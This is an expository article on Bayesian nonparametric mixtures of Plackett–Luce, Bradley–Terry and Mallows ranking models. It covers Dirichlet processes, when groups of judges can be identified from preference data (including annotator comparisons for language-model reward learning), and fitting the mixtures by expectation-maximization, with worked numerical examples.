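# Bayesian nonparametric mixtures of Plackett–Luce, Bradley–Terry and Mallows models for people who rank differently

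## Ranking models, groups of judges and the Dirichlet process

Ranking data record the order in which people, called judges, place a set of items, such as candidates on a ballot, films, degree courses, or two answers from a language model of which an annotator picks the better. A statistical model of rankings gives every possible order a probability. The classical models have a single centre, either one best order or one list of scores, from which each judge departs more or less at random. This is reasonable when judges share a taste and apply it with some noise, but when their tastes differ in kind, the centre may represent hardly any of them. Mixture models divide the judges into groups and give each group its own ranking model. A Bayesian nonparametric mixture also infers the number of groups together with the grouping.

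### What an average ranking hides

In 1980 the American Psychological Association asked its members to rank five candidates for president, and 5,738 of the 15,449 voters ranked all five. Diaconis (1989) analysed those complete ballots in *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data*, and statisticians have often used them since. Huang and Guestrin (2010), in *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings*, report how many voters put each candidate in each place. The average ranks calculated from these counts are 2.84 for Bevan, 2.92 for Kiesler, 2.99 for Wright, 3.09 for Siegle and 3.16 for Iscoe. Random ballots would average 3 for every candidate, so judged by these averages alone, the members had almost no preference.

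Kiesler, who won, took the most first places (1,609, or 28%), but 1,326 voters (23%) ranked him last. His average rank is near the middle, even though third was the place voters gave him least often (793). Kiesler and Bevan were research psychologists, Siegle and Wright were clinical psychologists, and Iscoe was a community psychologist. According to *Uncovering and Displaying the Coherent Groups of Rank Data* (2021), voters favored either the research pair or the clinical pair.

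The number of voter groups is harder to determine. The same paper could interpret only two of the groups that its method extracted. *Angle-Based Models for Ranking Data* (2017) fitted mixtures of one to five groups to the same ballots, and three groups scored best on the deviance information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity. Two careful analyses of a small, well-known dataset thus differ on the number of groups, which is a fair reason to treat it as unknown too.

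### Three models for one group

The simplest data are comparisons of two items. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a positive number w_i, its worth, and sets

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item of worth 3 beats an item of worth 1 with probability 3/4. Only the ratio matters, so worths of 30 and 10 give the same probability. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, mention the World Chess Federation among the model's users, with players as the items and skill as the worth. An item's reward is the logarithm of its worth, r_i = log w_i. The probability that item i beats item j is then 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), which depends only on the difference between their rewards.

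The Plackett–Luce model extends this to longer lists by repeated choice without replacement. As Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences*, describe it, the judge picks a first item with probability proportional to worth, then a second from those that remain, and so on. For a list a_1, a_2, …, a_t,

P(a_1, …, a_t) = (w of a_1)/S_1 × (w of a_2)/S_2 × … × (w of a_t)/S_t,

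where S_i is the total worth of the items still available at stage i. Let A, B and C have worths 3, 2 and 1. The order A, B, C then has probability 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 1/3. With two items only the first choice is uncertain, and the formula is Bradley–Terry again. A top-t ranking, in which the judge names only the first t places, needs no special treatment either: the product simply stops after t factors.

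The formula rests on Luce's choice axiom, which *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) describes as treating a choice from a subset as a choice from the whole set, conditioned on its falling in the subset. If A is three times as likely to be picked as C when B is available, it is still three times as likely when B is not. Equivalently, each item k arrives after an exponentially distributed time with rate w_k, and the order of arrival is the ranking. On a logarithmic scale, this amounts to the judge adding random noise to each item's reward and sorting by the result, which makes Plackett–Luce a random utility model. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) notes that the Mallows model is not a random utility model.

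A Mallows model has no scores. Its parameters are a consensus ranking σ_0 and a precision θ ≥ 0, and the probability of a ranking σ falls with its distance from the consensus:

P(σ) = exp(−θ × d(σ, σ_0)) / Z(θ).

The usual distance d is Kendall's, the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, and as θ grows the rankings gather round the consensus. Take the consensus A, B, C and θ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, so that each pair out of order halves the probability. The six possible orders have weights 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to Z = 21/8, and the consensus itself has probability 8/21. For the same three items the two models give:

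| Order | Plackett–Luce, worths 3, 2, 1 | Mallows, consensus A B C, θ = log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0.333 | 0.381 |
| A C B | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| B A C | 0.250 | 0.190 |
| B C A | 0.083 | 0.095 |
| C A B | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| C B A | 0.067 | 0.048 |

The numbers are close, but the models impose different constraints. Plackett–Luce worths express strength of preference, so they can put A barely ahead of B and B far ahead of C. Under the Mallows model with Kendall's distance, a judge agrees with the consensus on the order of any two neighbouring items in it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), here 2/3, wherever the pair stands in the list. The generalized Mallows model relaxes this with a separate precision for each position.

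Plackett–Luce always satisfies the choice axiom. A Mallows model need not, because its choice probabilities depend on each item's position among those available. A Mallows ranking under Kendall's distance is also built in stages, which the code in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models* (Meilă and Chen, 2010) makes explicit. At each stage, the judge passes over s of the remaining items, in consensus order, with probability proportional to exp(−θs). In the example, A is four times as likely as C to come first. If B is removed, A is only twice as likely as C to come first, because they are then one place apart in the consensus order instead of two.

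Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, argue for Mallows over Plackett–Luce, which they say is insensitive to differences low in the list and, because its only parameters are scores, can represent a narrower range of rankings. The first criticism seems a little strong, since worths of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 order the end of a list as firmly as its beginning. Their other objection, that judges may not build a ranking from the top down, is stronger.

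The choice of distance gives a Mallows model some of its flexibility. The footrule distance, for instance, adds up how many places each item has moved. According to *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014), most work has still kept to Kendall's distance and a few others because their constant Z(θ) has a closed form. With n items and Kendall's distance, Z(θ) is the product, over j from 1 to n − 1, of (1 − exp(−(n − j + 1)θ)) / (1 − exp(−θ)), which for the three items above gives 7/4 × 3/2 = 21/8. Zuccato and colleagues divide by the number of items inside the exponential, so a precision of 3 in their paper, with 30 items, is θ = 0.1 here. Several papers call θ a concentration parameter, which is also the name of a different parameter in the Dirichlet process.

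### Mixtures with a fixed number of groups

None of these models alone can describe the psychologists' ballots. In a Plackett–Luce model, the item with the most first places has the largest worth and is therefore the least likely to come last. Worths that reproduce the five candidates' shares of first places would put Kiesler last on about 10% of ballots, but he came last on 23%. A Mallows model with Kiesler first in its consensus ranking fails in the same way, because it gives him a smaller probability of each successively lower place. Meilă and Chen note that the generalized Mallows model has a single peak, so it suits only a limited range of data when used by itself.

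Two groups of voters, one with Kiesler near the top and one with him near the bottom, produce the observed pattern at once. A finite mixture makes this precise. It fixes a number of groups K, gives group c a share τ_c of the judges, and attaches a ranking model to each group. Nobody observes which group a judge belongs to, so the probability of a ranking R is a weighted sum:

P(R) = τ_1 × P(R | group 1) + … + τ_K × P(R | group K).

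Suppose that half the judges follow a Mallows model with consensus A, B, C and half follow one with consensus C, B, A, both with θ = 3. Each consensus accounts for about 45% of rankings. Every item has an average rank of exactly 2, so the averages alone would suggest that the judges are indifferent, even though nearly all of them have firm views.

A Bayesian version adds prior distributions. The standard prior for the shares is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of K positive numbers that sum to one. The prior for each group's own parameters is a base distribution, G_0. In the mixture of Zuccato and colleagues, every order is equally likely to be a group's consensus, and the precision comes from an exponential distribution cut off at a maximum. The analyst still has to choose K, because expectation-maximization, the usual way to fit a finite mixture, requires it before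 it starts.

### The Dirichlet process

One option is to let K go to infinity while giving each group a Dirichlet parameter of ψ/K, for some fixed number ψ. This weakens the prior as K grows, whereas a careless prior would put every judge in a separate group. Teh explains in the encyclopedia entry *Dirichlet Process* that once K is large, the number of groups that N judges actually occupy no longer depends on K and is roughly proportional to ψ log N. The limit is therefore a usable model, an infinite mixture whose prior is the Dirichlet process. Ferguson (1973) introduced the process in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, and Antoniak (1974) worked out many of the properties that clustering relies on in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes*.

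A draw from a Dirichlet process is itself a probability distribution. It consists of an endless list of groups, each with parameters from G_0 and with a share of the judges, and the shares sum to one. The number ψ is the concentration parameter (many papers write α), and it governs how the shares fall out. Sethuraman's stick-breaking construction of 1994 builds them directly. Start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction V_1 as the share of group 1. Break a fraction V_2 off what is left for group 2, and carry on in the same way:

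τ_k = V_k × (1 − V_1) × … × (1 − V_(k−1)), with every V_k drawn from a Beta(1, ψ) distribution.

*Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2012) gives the average share of group k as ψ^(k−1)/(1 + ψ)^k, so a larger ψ spreads the judges over more groups. For ψ = 1 the average shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first ten groups hold 99.9% of the judges on average. For ψ = 5 the shares begin 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, and the first ten groups hold 84%. Individual draws are much more irregular than these averages, since with ψ = 1 the first break is equally likely to fall anywhere along the stick.

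The same prior has a second form that never mentions the shares. Let the judges arrive one at a time, and suppose that N of them already sit in groups, with N_c in group c. Judge N + 1

- joins group c with probability N_c/(N + ψ);
- starts a new group with probability ψ/(N + ψ), with parameters drawn from G_0.

If ψ = 1 and nine judges are in groups of six and three, the tenth joins the group of six with probability 0.6, joins the group of three with probability 0.3 and starts a new group with probability 0.1. The literature calls this the Chinese restaurant process, with judges as customers and groups as tables. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) credits it to Aldous (1985), and a closely related urn scheme to Blackwell and MacQueen (1973). If judges kept arriving forever, the proportions of judges in the groups, in the order the groups formed, would follow the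 stick-breaking distribution.

The order in which the judges are seated is arbitrary and doesn't affect the probability of a grouping, which for a given ψ depends only on the sizes of the groups. With ψ = 1, for example, the probability that judges 1 and 2 share a group while judge 3 sits alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so is the probability that judges 1 and 3 share a group while judge 2 sits alone. Any two judges therefore share a group with prior probability 1/(1 + ψ), which Antoniak derives for the first two draws.

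The prior is less neutral about group sizes. A new judge is more likely to join a group that is already large, a tendency that *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* (2008) calls "rich-get-richer" and also finds in the stick-breaking form, where early breaks tend to be long. The Dirichlet process therefore favors a few large groups and a tail of small ones, and gives ten groups of equal size a low prior probability.

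It also carries an expectation about the number of groups. The judge who arrives when i others are already seated starts a group with probability ψ/(ψ + i), however those others are arranged, so the expected number of groups among N judges is

E(number of groups) = ψ/ψ + ψ/(ψ + 1) + … + ψ/(ψ + N − 1).

For ψ = 1 and N = 100 this comes to about 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. When N and ψ are both large the sum is close to ψ log(1 + N/ψ), and growth is logarithmic throughout:

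| Judges | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 27.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 38.5 |

With ψ = 1, a hundredfold increase in judges less than doubles the expected number of groups, whereas raising ψ from 1 to 5 triples it at N = 100. An analyst who picks ψ casually is therefore making a substantial assumption about the number of groups. Antoniak also shows that the expected number grows without limit as N does, even though new groups become ever rarer. Under this prior, an endless supply of judges would contain infinitely many groups, so no finite sample could reveal them all.

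These models are called "nonparametric" because the number of groups has no upper bound. Each group still has an ordinary parametric model, with either a consensus and a precision or a list of worths. A few models, including that of Caron and colleagues, also remove the limit on the number of items.

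## Checking whether the data can reveal groups at all

A prior that allows any number of groups is useful only if the data can distinguish one grouping from another. Some datasets cannot, however many judges they cover, because two quite different populations would produce the same answers. This depends mostly on how many answers each judge gave and whether the file records which answers came from the same judge. An analyst can check both before choosing a model.

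### One pair of items, two groups

If two equal-sized groups of judges compare items A and B, judges in one group might choose A with probability 0.9 and judges in the other with probability 0.1. When each judge compares the pair once, A wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the comparisons. It would also win 50% if every judge were indifferent. Recruiting more judges would only make the estimate of that 50% more precise.

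Now suppose each judge compares the pair twice, with the two answers independent given the judge's taste. A judge in either group gives the same answer both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whereas an indifferent judge does so with probability 0.5. Fifty judges are enough to detect this difference, because the standard error of an agreement rate near 50% is then about 7 percentage points. The groups are detectable only through the dependence between answers from the same judge. Without judge identifiers, the analyst can't match those answers and sees only that each item wins about 50% of the comparisons.

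Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) give the general rule in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, each judge has an expected score m, and the variance of m across judges, τ, measures persistent disagreement. Two different judges disagree more often than one judge disagrees with his or her own earlier answer, and the gap is exactly τ/2. In the example, m is either 0.8 or −0.8, so τ = 0.64. Different judges disagree 50% of the time and a single judge disagrees with his or her earlier answer 18% of the time, a gap of 32 points. The gap shrinks quickly as tastes converge. If the probabilities of choosing A are 0.6 and 0.4, τ falls to 0.04 and self-disagreement rises to 48%. The gap is then only 2 points, and it takes about 2,500 judges to bring it to two standard errors.

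A 50% split can also come from judges who have no preference, or would rather not answer, when the form makes them choose. Repeating a question does not distinguish these judges from those with noisy preferences, because both kinds repeat their earlier answer half the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that giving judges the option to abstain does distinguish them.

Their experiments use synthetic data generated from the proofs, so they don't test whether real people answer a repeated question independently. A judge who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make even indifferent judges look firmly divided. Asking different questions avoids this problem. Suppose the two groups also choose C over D with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A judge then picks both A and C with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the answers were unrelated. An analyst can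 test for this association without fitting a mixture, by shuffling the answers to each question among the judges and counting how often the shuffled data show at least as much association as the real data.

Persistent disagreement still does not establish how many groups there are. If 32% of judges always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% are indifferent, judges also agree with themselves 82% of the time (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5). Three answers per judge do not distinguish the two populations either, since all three agree for 73% of judges in both. The populations first differ at four answers, which all agree for 65.6% of judges with two groups and 68.5% with three. Detecting that difference would take roughly a thousand judges. In general, t answers per judge to one question determine only the first t moments of the distribution of judges' probabilities. K groups have 2K − 1 unknowns (K probabilities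 and K − 1 shares), so determining them takes at least 2K − 1 answers per judge, even when K is known.

### Full rankings and Plackett–Luce groups

A full ranking of n items contains many comparisons by the same judge, so a single ranking per judge may be enough to reveal groups. The formal question is whether the model is identifiable, meaning that no two parameter settings give the same probabilities to all possible data, unless they differ only in how the groups are numbered.

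Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of K Plackett–Luce groups is not identifiable with 2K − 1 items or fewer. For two groups that means three items or fewer. Their proof contains a recipe for populations that nobody could tell apart, and it yields this pair:

| Population | Share of judges | Worths of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1, 2, 2 |
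| First | 80% | 3, 1, 1 |
| Second | 70% | 4, 3, 3 |
| Second | 30% | 8, 1, 1 |

In both populations, A comes first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%, and B and C are equally likely to appear in either order. All six orders therefore have the same probabilities in both populations. But in one population a fifth of the judges like A least, while in the other both groups like it best. We couldn't tell whether that minority exists from rankings of these three items, however many we collected.

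The reason is that there are too few equations. If every item except A has the same worth within each group, only A's place carries information. The percentages of rankings that put A in each of the n places give n − 1 independent equations. K groups have 2K − 1 unknowns: K worths for A and K − 1 group shares. With 2K − 1 items, there are only 2K − 2 equations, one too few.

With four or more items, a mixture of two Plackett–Luce groups is always identifiable. If two different two-group mixtures produced the same distribution over rankings, the ranking distributions of their four groups would be linearly dependent. In the main case of the proof, the four groups' worths for one item would then be four different roots of the same cubic equation, which is impossible because a cubic has at most three.

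Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four Plackett–Luce groups to Irish ballots with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. By this theorem, five candidates are too few for even three groups, so Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well, though they do not show that one does. The psychologists' ballots also rank five candidates, so two Plackett–Luce groups would be safe there, but three would need a separate check.

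In practice a weaker property, generic identifiability, may be enough. It allows exceptions only on a set of measure zero, which worths picked at random would almost surely avoid. With n ≥ 6 items, Zhao and colleagues prove it for up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! Plackett–Luce groups, where the exclamation mark is a factorial. That allows 2 groups with six items, 6 with eight and 24 with ten. They divide the items into three sets. In a Plackett–Luce model a judge's orderings of separate sets are independent given the group, so one ranking gives three conditionally independent answers, and they can use a theorem on three-way arrays to show that the groups are recoverable. The factorial is the number of possible orderings of one of the two larger sets.

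### Mallows groups

Mallows mixtures are easier to analyse when all groups share a known precision θ. A ranking can be written as a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each pair of items. With Kendall's distance d, exp(−θ × d) is then a product over the pairs, with a factor of exp(−θ) where the ranking and the consensus disagree and 1 where they agree. The two-by-two table of these factors for a single pair is positive definite whenever θ > 0. Multiplying over all pairs and keeping only the answers that form a genuine ranking preserves this property, so the full table of exp(−θ × d) for every ranking and consensus is invertible. The probabilities of the n! orders therefore determine the share of every possible consensus ranking.

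Identifiability is harder to establish when the precision is unknown and differs between groups. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) credits Awasthi and colleagues (2014) with proving it for two Mallows groups, and Liu and Moitra (2018) with extending the proof to any constant number of groups. Both results are for complete rankings.

In the basic example, the groups are Mallows groups over two items, with opposite consensus rankings and precision θ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. An analyst who knew that θ = log 9 for everyone could infer two equal groups from the 50% alone, but only because the known precision rules out indifference. A single indifferent population would produce the same data.

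### Anonymous comparisons of several items

With more than two items, anonymous comparisons are slightly more informative than the basic example suggests. Suppose half the judges give A, B and C worths of 81, 9 and 1, and the other half are indifferent. Across all judges, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model with those two rates would give A odds of (7/3)² over C, which is a win probability of 84%. The actual pooled rate is 74%, so no single set of worths fits all three rates.

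Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, state the same condition as a sum. If one reward explains all three comparisons, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. Groups can make the sum much larger or smaller. In the paper's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the sum is 3 log 2. Three equal groups with firm orders ABC, BCA and CAB would produce these probabilities.

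For two Bradley–Terry groups and at least five items, Zhang and colleagues prove generic identifiability from anonymous single comparisons. Two groups over n items have 2n − 1 unknowns, allowing for the arbitrary scale of each group's worths, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items gives one equation. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to confirm one for a particular pair of groups. A theorem in algebraic geometry extends this to almost all other pairs of groups, and induction extends it to more items.

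This result qualifies the claim that dropping identifiers destroys the information, but it helps little in practice. The proof covers only two groups and assumes the pair probabilities are known exactly. The exceptions also include populations that an analyst would badly want to distinguish. If three quarters of the judges have worths 81, 9 and 1 and the rest have worths 1, 9 and 81, the pooled figures are again 70%, 70% and 74%. An analyst with only anonymous comparisons therefore cannot tell whether half the judges are indifferent or a quarter hold the opposite view.

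The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model holding exactly within each group. The same three percentages would arise if every judge had worths 81, 9 and 1 but answered half of the questions at random. With anonymous data, a group is a set of comparisons and need not correspond to a set of people. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) fit a Bradley–Terry mixture to comparisons of language-model responses, with the number of groups fixed beforehand. They built two of their training sets by pooling ratings on several criteria, so the groups to recover in those sets were criteria, which are a legitimate target but a different one from groups of people.

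*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that even the average reward cannot be recovered in general. If a third of the judges choose A over B with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.3, A wins 50% of comparisons, but the average difference in reward is 0.17 in A's favour, rather than zero as in the basic example.

### Choosing between two items or among three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this symmetry to argue about how to question annotators. In their model, each annotator has a list of weights β, and a response's reward is the weighted sum of its known features. They aim to recover the distribution of β across an unlimited supply of annotators who each answer once. If half the annotators have weights β and half have −β, they split 50–50 on every pair of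 responses whatever β is, so binary comparisons cannot identify the distribution.

This does not contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because the two results concern different classes of population. An annotator with weights β and one with weights −β cancel exactly in every comparison. Replacing indifferent annotators with equal numbers of opposites therefore doesn't change the overall choice probabilities, and neither does replacing one set of opposites with another. When tastes vary smoothly across a population, nearly every taste has some holders of its opposite, so such a swap is always possible. With just two groups, a swap is possible only by exact coincidence, which is why identification fails there only on a set of measure zero.

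Asking each judge to name the best of three items, A, B and C, can distinguish the two populations that anonymous pairs could not. B is chosen by 22% of judges if half are indifferent, but by only 10% if a quarter have the opposite taste, because B is then the middle item for everyone. A judge who chooses B must prefer it to both A and C, so a single answer contains two linked comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem of Fox and colleagues (2012) under which one such choice per annotator identifies the whole distribution of β, given mild conditions and enough variety in the features of the responses.

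Variety is necessary because, as *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves, even complete orderings of three items at a time do not identify two Plackett–Luce groups in the strict sense. The populations in the earlier table show why. If we add any number of items with the same worth as B and C, every set of three still gives the same probabilities in both populations.

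The subtitle of the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", overstates what the paper proves. The proof assumes one binary answer per annotator. Its counterexample fails if each annotator gives a second answer, because annotators with opposed preferences then answer more consistently than indifferent ones. The paper's fitting algorithm, EM-DPO, uses this dependence by combining all of each annotator's answers. Three-way questions are a substitute for repeated answers from the same person, useful when each person answers only once.

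Sorted by what each judge supplies, the results fit together:

| Each judge supplies | Population | Identifiable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Two Bradley–Terry groups, five or more items | Generically | Zhang and colleagues |
| One comparison | Any distribution of linear rewards | No | Chidambaram and colleagues |
| One choice among three | Two groups with worths, four or more items | Generically | Zhang and colleagues |
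| One choice among three | Any distribution of linear rewards, varied features | Yes | Chidambaram and colleagues, after Fox and colleagues |
| Two answers to one question | Any | Persistent disagreement only | Saravanan and colleagues |
| One full ranking | K Plackett–Luce groups, at most 2K − 1 items | No | Zhao and colleagues |
| One full ranking | Two Plackett–Luce groups, four or more items | Yes | Zhao and colleagues |
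| One full ranking | Constant number of Mallows groups | Yes | Liu and Moitra, as Zhang and colleagues report |

### Why an infinite mixture does not help

An infinite mixture cannot supply information missing from the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two populations are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. If the populations are indistinguishable, that ratio is 1 at every sample size, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

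In the basic example with one comparison per judge, the data determine only the overall share of choices that go to A. For everything else, the posterior is the prior conditioned on that share. With 1,000 judges, the estimated number of groups will therefore be near the Dirichlet process's prior mean, which is about 7.5 if the analyst chose ψ = 1 and about 27 if the analyst chose ψ = 5.

The output can also appear to reveal groups when the data cannot. Suppose ψ = 1 and the base distribution is uniform over the probability of choosing A. Two judges then share a group with prior probability 0.5. If both choose A, the posterior probability rises to 0.57, and if they choose differently, it falls to 0.40. A co-clustering matrix, which gives this probability for every pair of judges, will therefore show one block of judges who chose A and another of judges who chose B. The same blocks appear whether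 the judges form two groups with opposite preferences or are all indifferent between A and B.

Removing the limit on K makes identification harder, because theorems that only compare two-group mixtures with each other no longer apply. An infinite mixture of Plackett–Luce models allows more groups than strict identifiability permits, however many items there are. Even full rankings can leave the number of groups ambiguous. For example, six equal-sized Mallows groups over three items, one centred on each possible order and all with the same precision, make every order equally likely, as does a single group with no preference among the items. The Dirichlet process will normally favour the single group, which may well be sensible, but this preference for simplicity is built into the prior.

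### What the dataset must contain

- An identifier that links all the answers of each judge. Without one, the analyst can recover groups only by trusting the exact form of the ranking model.
- More than one linked answer per judge. Several comparisons will do, as will a ranking of three or more items or a choice among three.
- More answers per judge, or longer rankings, the more groups the analyst hopes to distinguish. For K Plackett–Luce groups and full rankings, 2K items is the minimum for strict identifiability, and six items is where the general result on generic identifiability starts.
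- Items in common across judges, assigned without regard to taste. Chidambaram and colleagues assume such an assignment explicitly. If judges pick their own questions, differences in what they were asked can pass for differences in taste.
- An option to abstain or declare a tie, if it matters whether an even split reflects noisy preferences or none.

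## Fitting a fixed number of groups by expectation-maximization

When a dataset can distinguish groups, the established way to find them is to fix the number of groups, K, fit the mixture, and repeat for other values of K. An infinite mixture is worth the extra effort only if it improves on this baseline. For a given K, neither the judges' groups nor the groups' models are known, but each can be estimated from the other. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the models, uses Bayes' rule to work out the judges' probable groups, refits each group's model, and repeats. *Analysis of Irish third-level college applications data* (Gormley and Murphy, 2006) applies EM to applicants who each listed up to ten degree courses.

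### The two steps for Plackett–Luce groups

The E-step takes the current shares τ and worths w and calculates the probability z_sc that judge s, who gave the ranking R_s, belongs to group c:

z_sc = τ_c × P(R_s | w_c) / (τ_1 × P(R_s | w_1) + … + τ_K × P(R_s | w_K)).

Take four items and two groups with equal shares. The current worths of A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in group 1, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 in group 2. Three judges rank everything and a fourth names only a favourite:

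| Ranking | Probability under group 1 | Probability under group 2 | z for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133 | 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7 = 0.010 | 0.93 |
| B A D C | 3/10 × 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.057 | 2/10 × 1/8 × 4/7 = 0.014 | 0.80 |
| D C B A | 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7 = 0.010 | 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133 | 0.07 |
| C only | 2/10 = 0.200 | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.40 |

The M-step refits each group, counting judge s as a fraction z_sc of a member of group c. Group 1's new share is the average of the last column, 0.55. The worths are harder to update because every stage of every ranking contributes a term −log S, where S is the total worth of the items still available, so the worths can't be optimized separately.

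Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, separates them with an inequality. For positive x and y, −log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y, with equality when x = y. Let x be the unknown total S and y its value at the current worths. Each awkward logarithm then becomes a linear term, and the result is a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current worths and lies below it elsewhere. Each item's worth now appears only in an expression of the form a log w − b w, which is largest at w = a/b. The update for item i in group c is therefore

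new w_i = (number of times the judges picked i) / (sum of 1/S over the stages at which i was available),

where both counts weight judge s by z_sc, and last place is not a pick because no choice remains. For A in group 1, the picks come to 0.93 + 0.80 = 1.73 and the denominator is 0.351, so its worth rises from 4 to 4.94. Another way to see this is that the current worths predict 4 × 0.351 = 1.40 picks, and the update multiplies A's worth by the ratio of actual to predicted picks. The other worths in group 1 become 4.59, 1.30 and 0.81. A and B have gained on C and D because the two judges who dominate the group put them in the top two places.

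Hunter calls this a minorize-maximize (MM) algorithm. Raising the simpler function cannot lower the likelihood, so one update after each E-step is enough to keep the fit from getting worse. For a single Plackett–Luce model of the 83 drivers in the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, the update converged in 26 iterations and needed about a 65th of the arithmetic of a modified Newton–Raphson method. Hunter thought 26 iterations surprisingly few, since MM algorithms often take several hundred. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) later showed that the method converges at essentially the same rate as gradient descent.

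Caron and Doucet derive the same formula from waiting times. In the arrival-time version of Plackett–Luce, the wait for the next item at any stage is exponentially distributed with rate S, so its mean is 1/S. If the waits were known, we could estimate an item's worth like any other rate, by dividing its number of arrivals by the total time it spent waiting to arrive. Because the waits are unknown, the E-step uses their means instead, which gives exactly Hunter's update. The MM step is therefore a form of EM. Caron and Doucet fill in only the wait for the first arrival at each stage rather than every item's arrival time, so less information is missing and the algorithm converges faster.

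This version also makes it easy to add a prior. If each worth has a Gamma prior with shape a and rate b, the update adds a − 1 to the item's number of picks and b to its waiting time, as if they had been observed earlier.

### Mallows groups require a search over rankings

With Mallows groups, the E-step has the same form and the new shares are again averages of z. But the M-step must also find each group's consensus ranking, the order σ that minimises the sum of z_sc × d(R_s, σ) over all judges. Unlike a worth, a ranking can't be adjusted continuously to improve the fit, and the number of possible orders grows from 3.6 million for ten items to 2.4 quintillion for twenty.

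In *MSmix*, Crispino, Mollica and Modugno (2024) survey how software finds each group's consensus ranking. One R package checks every order, which is infeasible with 12 or more items. Another keeps moving to a neighbouring order as long as the fit improves. Their own package, MSmix, avoids the search by using Spearman's distance, the sum of the squared differences between the places that two rankings give each item. The consensus is then the items sorted by their average rank, with each judge weighted by z_sc. The precision θ is the solution of a one-dimensional equation that sets the distance expected under the model equal to the average distance in the group.

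Choosing a distance for this convenience can change the consensus ranking. Suppose three judges rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Under Kendall's distance the consensus is A, B, C, since a majority prefers A to each of the others. The average ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so under Spearman's distance the consensus is B, A, C. Spearman's distance squares the differences in rank, which gives extra weight to the two judges who ranked A last.

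Incomplete rankings also require more computation in a Mallows mixture than in a Plackett–Luce mixture. EM for a Mallows mixture has to consider every full ranking compatible with what the judge reported. If a judge ranks 3 of 10 items, there are 5,040 such rankings. Crispino and colleagues report that this becomes impractical beyond about ten missing places in large samples. MSmix can instead fill in the missing places at random from the current model at each iteration.

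### Choosing K with the Bayesian information criterion

More groups can only raise the maximum likelihood, so the likelihood alone cannot choose K. The usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, which Gormley and Murphy, in *Clustering ranked preference data using sociodemographic covariates*, write as

BIC = −2 × (maximized log-likelihood) + (number of parameters) × log N,

where N is the number of judges. The analyst fits K = 1, 2, 3 and so on and keeps the fit with the smallest value. (Some software reverses the sign.) Gormley and Murphy cite theoretical results on its consistency, but also a warning about using such criteria to separate many groups in a small sample.

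K Plackett–Luce groups over n items have K(n − 1) free worths and K − 1 free shares. Each additional group therefore adds n parameters, and it lowers BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than (n/2) log N, where N is the number of judges. With 10 items and 1,000 judges, the log-likelihood must rise by more than 34.5.

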